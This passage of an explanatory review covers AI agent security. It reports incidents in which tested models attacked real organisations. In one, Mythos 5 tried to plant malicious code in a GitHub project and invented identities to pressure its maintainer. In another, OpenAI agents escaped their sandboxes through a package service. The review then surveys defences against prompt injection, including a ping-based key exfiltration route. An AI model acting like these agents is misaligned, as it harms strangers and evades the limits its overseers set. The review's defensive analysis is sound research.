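In July, Anthropic emphasised how the prompt described the test environment, and suggested that the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had been accurate about internet access. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model has aims or behaviour its developers didn't intend. Test networks often include realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance is weak evidence that it is real.

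The competing interpretation is that the models had enough evidence and ignored it. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real in all four runs and carried on. The research model stopped despite receiving the same false assurance, so the assurance alone didn't determine what a model would do. Anthropic later put more of the blame on the model in its September assessment of Mythos 5, summarised in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026).

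A model also doesn't need to be certain that a target is real to have good reason to stop. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that the internet it can access is real, then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Its estimate should rise to about 9%, which is high enough that it shouldn't publish malware that could infect strangers' computers.

In a separate incident in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 on a simulated network with internet access deliberately switched on. OpenAI, whose model took part in the same evaluation, says the prompt identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on October 23, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned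 actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most detailed case, it tried to add malicious code to an unrelated GitHub project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

Anthropic replayed this run with changes to what the model read. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports the results:

| Point in the run | What the researchers added | Result |
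|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Nothing | Started the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | A warning in the model's notes that real people could be harmed | Started the attack in 13% |
| During the attack | Nothing | Stopped on its own in 2% |
| During the attack | Explicit evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

The early warning made a large difference, which supports the view that a model's conduct depends heavily on how it understands its situation beforehand, but the later evidence made little difference, which supports the rival view. However, the two changes differed in content as well as timing, and all the replays started from a single run. The choice of model also matters, since Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models started the attack in 0 to 13% of replays under similar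 conditions.

AISI's test didn't include a false claim of isolation, so these replays can't show how much such a claim contributed to the accidents at Irregular. Researchers could measure that by running Irregular's scenario on a sealed network with a simulated internet and changing only the sentence about internet access. If a model attacked outside companies equally often with both versions, the false assurance would explain little of its behaviour.

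## Tests of defences when the environment is not trusted

Anthropic misunderstood what Irregular had built and mistakenly told its models that a test network had no internet access. Defences for agents also rely on assumptions, such as that a tool's code, the harness or a record kept by someone else can be trusted. An attacker who controls the trusted component can defeat the defence, however well it performed in tests. Most published tests confine the attacker to one field or one tool's output, so defences against stronger attackers have to be judged by how they work.

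### Training the model to disregard planted text

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, train a model to act as if planted instructions weren't there. A frozen copy of the model first invents small software environments, each with tools, a user request and a program that checks for success. It carries out the tasks and, in separate calls, writes injections for some of the tool outputs. A second copy, the student, then trains on the same runs with and without the injections. At each position i in the model's output, training minimises

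KL(qᵢ ‖ p(· | hᵢ′)),

where KL is the divergence used earlier to compare two distributions. Here qᵢ is the frozen copy's distribution for the next token after the clean history, p is the student's distribution, and hᵢ′ is the history with or without injections. The student learns to continue from a poisoned history as the original model would have continued from a clean one.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in a tool's output breaks legitimate tasks. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password on its own, which requires a verification code that the agent can retrieve with its tools. The original model retrieves the code and completes the task, but after ordinary defensive training it stops and asks the user for the code. Dhouib and colleagues think this happens because such training often penalises following text from tools and seldom rewards it. Their own tasks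 therefore include many in which a tool's output correctly names the next step.

An older training method, SecAlign++, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo about as much as RAISED did, but the model completed 77.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.5% for RAISED and 84.5% without a defence. The gap was wider on AgentDyn, at 45.6% against 60.0%. Attack success is a poor measure by itself. A filter called PromptGuard 2 reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of user tasks that the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%. With RAISED, that share rose to 80.5%.

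The RAISED tests used fixed attacks that nobody had tuned against the trained model. When He et al. tested a model from the same line of work as SecAlign++, fixed attacks succeeded in 1.6% of cases, but an attacker who kept revising the text succeeded in 24.6%. RAISED might do better, but its 1.0% attack success rate isn't evidence of how it would perform against such an attacker.

The training also doesn't help with false facts, such as the $171 total that the hostile page-reading tool returns for a $231 order. The original model would pay after reading such a page, and the student has learned to do the same.

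### Checking each action before it runs

AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues propose, tests whether the agent would still take an action if the content it had read were less commanding. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the harness runs the same model again with the same earlier actions but rewritten observations. One rewriting step turns structured snippets, such as a ready-made function call, into plain prose. Another turns commands into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says to send the report. If the second run proposes an equivalent call, the harness executes the original. Otherwise it blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

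In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, 12.2% of attacks succeeded when the harness applied only the first step, and none succeeded when it applied both. The attacks also failed when the agent worked directly from the rewritten text, but the agent then completed only 61.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.6% when the harness used the rewritten text only as a check. Rewriting probably loses details that the agent needs.

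The researchers tested AttriGuard against an automated, adaptive attacker, which was given a description of the defence, feedback on what the defence had blocked and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and six with Llama 3.3 70B. A further 300 attempts per case produced no more successes on Gemini. Another defence, MELON, had stopped every fixed attack on these cases, but the adaptive attacker beat it in 50 of the 61. Every successful attack on AttriGuard made the agent open a particular website, which could pass for a reasonable way to research the user's question. These tests used stricter rewriting than the main ones, so the low success rates come with a somewhat greater loss of useful work.

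*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model that never reads the untrusted pages. This model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request, the agent's proposed tool call and a short structured history of earlier calls. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. If a check fails, the agent receives an explanation and one chance to revise the call. The harness executes the revised call without checking it again.

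The retry preserves much of the agent's usefulness. Under indirect attack, the agent completed 66.7% of user tasks with the retry and 13.3% when bad calls were simply blocked. The researchers also tried planted text that told the checker to skip its checks, and none of these attacks succeeded. This is weaker evidence than the AttriGuard test, which searched through many tricks instead of trying one kind.

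Neither defence would stop the $231 payment. AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to preserve facts, so the rewritten page still gives the total as $171, and the agent pays in the second run too. AgentVisor's checker doesn't read the page, and it correctly finds that a purchase from the named supplier serves the user's request. Ying and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can't alter the tools or the system that runs them.

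### Labelling who could have written what

A shop's page mixes text from the shop, its sellers and its customers, but a tool often passes all of it to the agent as one block. The defence in *PIPES* records who could have written each part of a tool's reply and what that part should contain. In the noodle example from earlier, a restaurant's tag states the platform's rating. The defence removes the tag before the agent reads the reply, because the tag should describe the food and a restaurant has no authority to state the platform's rating, even a true one.

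Emails and web pages can contain almost anything, so the defence uses the agent's earlier steps to predict what the agent should find. If the agent has opened an inbox to find a GitHub verification code, it should find a code in a message from GitHub. An email from another sender that claims to replace the code doesn't match that prediction. The check depends on the email program identifying the sender correctly.

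In these tests, the adaptive attacker described earlier could also read the defence's reasoning. The defence still cut the attacker's success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% on Gemma and from 21.6% to 1.1% on GPT-5.6 Luna. A guardrail that reviewed the agent's actions did much worse on the delivery, in-store and travel tasks, where 29% to 50% of attacks on Gemma still succeeded.

| Defence | Test | Attack success (%) | Useful work without an attack (%) | Success of adaptive attacks (%) |
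|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISED | AgentDojo, Gemma 4 12B | 39.5 → 1.0 | 84.5 → 83.5 | Not tested |
| AttriGuard | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0 → 0.0 | 57.6 → 67.4 | 6.6 |
| AgentVisor | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.1 → 0.7 | 85.0 → 85.0 | 0.0, for one kind of attack |
| PIPES | VitaBench and AgentDyn, Gemma 4 31B | 84.7 → 2.3 | 90.6 → 92.5 | 2.3 |

The rows for AttriGuard and AgentVisor show results for the most successful fixed attack. The models, tasks and attacks differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The rise in useful work with AttriGuard is specific to Gemini. On Llama, useful work fell from 59.8% to 54.4%. Both defences also slow the agent down. AttriGuard increased the average time for an AgentDojo task on Gemini from 11 to 32 seconds, and AgentVisor made ordinary tasks take about 1.4 times as long.

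PIPES comes closest to dealing with false facts, but it checks whether a source may make a claim, not whether the claim is true. It also accepts numbers as trusted reference data once their format is valid. On a hostile shop's page, it would therefore check everything else against the false price. It might remove a customer's review saying that the shop had really charged $231, because the review contradicts that price. The researchers didn't test this case.

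### Limits that don't depend on the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several American universities and two security groups, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component. Just as an operating system restricts what a program can do instead of relying on it to behave well, a separate piece of software, called a reference monitor, should check each of the agent's actions against a written policy. The agent should have only the permissions its task needs (least privilege, or least authority) and should run in isolation from everything else. The policy should hold whether a bad action comes from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims.

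The monitor has to check every route to an action, which is hard. At one time, Claude Code required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. `ping` first looks up the computer's name on the internet. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent put a secret key into that name, and the lookup would then send the key to the attacker.

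The paper traces eleven real attacks to failures of this kind and argues that its principles could have prevented many of them. It didn't rerun the attacks with better limits in place, so it didn't measure how many those limits would have prevented.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were running in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. They used a shared service for downloading software packages to exchange messages and reach outside servers. The paper attributes the escape to gaps in the limits, which let the package service make requests on the agents' behalf and let the agents write to it. A sceptic might instead conclude that capable models will escape any limits. The paper accepts that such containment is hard to build, but adds that developers can inspect a written policy and tighten it. If the enforcement works, removing a permission never allows something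 that the policy previously forbade, whereas retraining a model offers no such assurance.

In the pump purchase, the policy might allow one payment of up to $200 to the named supplier. Whether this limit works depends on who enforces it. If the harness checks the total reported by the page-reading tool, which is $171, it approves the payment. If the bank enforces the limit, for example through a single-use card number capped at $200, it checks the actual charge of $231 and declines. The bank's limit holds even if the attacker runs the whole agent loop, provided the attacker can't change the card's settings.

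Monitoring an agent's actions can't reveal everything those actions cause. *AGATE* (2026) calls the harness the natural place to enforce rules, because every action by the model that affects the host computer passes through it. However, a remote service can produce effects that the harness never observes. For example, the harness can record that the agent ordered a new pump, but not which pump the warehouse packed.

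### What the limits cost

The main practical objection to limiting agents is that it makes them slower and less useful. He and colleagues' tests of CaMeL, a design that sets the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, support this objection. CaMeL stopped every static attack, but with Gemini it completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 57.6% for an undefended agent. Under attack, it took 165 seconds per task instead of 11.

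The position paper replies that robust models can help but shouldn't make the final decision, because natural-language instructions are ambiguous and a model can respond differently when an attacker changes the wording. It recommends letting the model interpret and plan while an independent mechanism enforces the limits. It also concedes that nobody has a reliable way to turn a user's request into a formal policy. If a model writes the policy, its errors can end up in the policy instead of in the agent's actions.

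The strength of the objection depends on the limit. Most of CaMeL's drawbacks seem to come from planning without seeing the data. A card with a $200 cap still lets the agent search, compare and change its plan, and it requires no extra model calls. The cap is also easier to write as a rule than a requirement like "a pump that fits". Developers could therefore use strict limits for money, credentials and deletion, and lighter checks elsewhere. An attack success rate of 6.6% may be tolerable when the worst outcome is a visit to an unwanted website, but probably not when it is an irreversible payment.

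### Asking the shop or asking the bank

Bayes' rule shows how much an agent learns by checking its own work:

odds of fraud after the answer = odds before × P(answer | fraud) / P(answer | no fraud).

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that the reported total of $171 is false. It reloads the order page through the same tool, and the page again shows $171. A tool reporting the true total would show $171 again, and so would a tool falsifying it. The probability of seeing $171 is 1 in either case, so the estimate stays at 2% no matter how many times the agent reloads the page. For the same reason, a hostile supplier's confirmation of an order gives the agent no evidence.

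The bank keeps its own record of what the supplier charged. The record shows $171 whenever that is the true total. Suppose that when the true total is $231, the record shows $231 in 99% of cases and $171 in the other 1%, perhaps because the shop takes the remaining $60 later. A record of $171 then reduces the chance of fraud from 2% to about 0.02%, while a record of $231 exposes the false total.

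To prevent the loss rather than just reveal it later, the bank has to show the user the amount and the payee before it pays, and let the user refuse. The position paper's warning about human error applies here, because this check doesn't protect a user who approves every request without reading it. The bank's message also has to reach the user through a channel the attacker doesn't control. A hostile relay could remove the message from the model's input, and the page-reading tool could alter the bank's website, so a message to the user's phone would be safer than one to the agent.

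The independent source must also know the fact in question. For example, only someone who opens the parcel can check the pump's condition. For research agents, *PIPES* cites a proposal by Schlichtkrull that the agent compare each document with others that support or contradict it. This checks whether a document is true more directly than labels do, but it fails if the attacker also wrote the other documents.

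### Protecting the connection to the model

None of the four defences tested on AgentDojo, VitaBench and AgentDyn addresses a relay that alters the model's reply before it reaches the harness. Liu and colleagues, who studied 428 routers, also tested three measures that a customer can apply without the provider's help. VPN Central's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* describes how these measures work, and Crosley reports the results.

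A fail-closed policy gate refuses every tool call or command that isn't on a local list of permitted ones. It blocked all the altered calls in the researchers' own test set and wrongly refused 1.0% of harmless ones. But when the attacker knew about the gate, every altered call got through. This can happen because an attacker may be able to do harm with a permitted command, as the `ping` case shows.

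Anomaly screening uses a model trained on normal tool calls to flag unusual ones. It caught 89% of plain injections but only about half of those designed to evade it. If an attacker replaces one ordinary package name with another, there is little unusual to flag.

An append-only log records messages so that nobody can later edit them unnoticed. It can help a victim work out which commands ran and which router delivered them, but it doesn't stop an altered command. By itself, it also can't show whether the model or the router wrote a command, because the customer records the reply only after the router has handled it.

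The provider could settle that question by signing its replies. Liu and colleagues recommend this, and *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) also proposes a defence based on provider signatures. According to Crosley, the router study found no major provider that offers them. One possible design works like this:

1. The harness sends its request and keeps a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the text.
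2. The provider computes a hash of the request it received and signs this hash together with the model's reply, using a private key.
3. The harness verifies the signature with the provider's public key and compares the two hashes. It executes a tool call only if both checks pass.

This design exposes a swapped delivery address, and also any change the relay makes to what the model reads, because the hashes would differ. But routers often translate requests between providers' formats, so either the harness would need to know the exact translation or routers would have to stop changing the text.

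Signatures don't stop the relay from copying passwords, and they wouldn't help if the attacker runs the harness, because the attacker can leave out the check. If a hostile page deceives the model, the provider still signs the resulting bad decision. A signature proves only who sent a message, not that its content is true. The position paper makes the same point about signed documentation and concludes that content shouldn't be trusted automatically because its origin is verified.

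### Whether several defences add up

Developers usually combine defences, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks.

AgentVisor's three checks catch different attacks. Without the check on the agent's role, 39.0% of direct prompt injections succeeded, and without the check on the user's goal, 13.3% of indirect ones succeeded.

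The *PIPES* comparison is less encouraging. On Gemma's three VitaBench groups, 89.4% of attacks succeeded on average without a defence, 38.6% with the action guardrail and 19.1% with PromptArmor, which removes planted instructions from tool replies. If the two defences failed independently, about 8% of attacks would get past both. The researchers didn't test that pair, but they tested DRIFT, which also covers both actions and tool replies, and 17.9% of attacks still succeeded. DRIFT uses different components, so this only suggests that a second layer can add little. The position paper also cites work in which attacks tuned separately against a model and its guard defeated the two combined.

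*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) tests layers of defence on agents in isolated containers, with attacks arriving only over A2A, a protocol for messages between agents. Its results would not show how the same layers perform against a dishonest shop or a relay.

RAISED, AttriGuard, AgentVisor and PIPES would all let the agent pay based on a false price that the shop shows consistently, so using all four would probably stop no more of these payments than using one. A card with a spending limit or a check against the bank's own record would add more protection than a fifth filter, because neither relies on the shop's pages.

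### Which defences work at which position

In the table, "tested" means an experiment described above put the attacker in that position, and "inferred" means the rating is a judgement based on the defence's design. "Instructions only" means the defence should still resist planted commands but not false facts. The last column assumes a hostile relay. If the attacker runs the harness instead, only the two measures at the bank still work.

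| Defence | User's prompt | One field | All observations | Observations and actions | Agent loop (relay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISED | Inferred: no | Tested: yes, fixed attacks | Inferred: instructions only | Inferred: instructions only | Inferred: no |
| AttriGuard | Inferred: no | Tested: mostly, including adaptive attacks | Inferred: instructions only | Inferred: instructions only | Inferred: no |
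| AgentVisor | Tested: yes, if the request breaks the operator's rules | Tested: yes, few adaptive attacks | Inferred: instructions only | Inferred: instructions only | Inferred: no |
| PIPES | Inferred: no | Tested: mostly, including adaptive attacks | Inferred: little | Inferred: little | Inferred: no |
| Fail-closed gate | Inferred: partly | Inferred: partly | Inferred: partly | Inferred: partly | Tested: yes for fixed attacks, no for adaptive ones |
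| Anomaly screening | Inferred: partly | Inferred: partly | Inferred: little | Inferred: little | Tested: partly |
| Append-only log | Inferred: evidence afterwards | Inferred: evidence afterwards | Inferred: evidence afterwards | Inferred: evidence afterwards | Inferred: evidence afterwards |
| Signed replies | Inferred: no | Inferred: no | Inferred: no | Inferred: no | Inferred: exposes altered replies |
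| Card capped by the bank | Inferred: limits the loss | Inferred: limits the loss | Inferred: limits the loss | Inferred: limits the loss | Inferred: limits the loss |
| Bank's record, sent to the user | Inferred: exposes a wrong amount or payee | Inferred: exposes a wrong amount or payee | Inferred: exposes a wrong amount or payee | Inferred: exposes a wrong amount or payee, not wrong goods | Inferred: exposes a wrong amount or payee |
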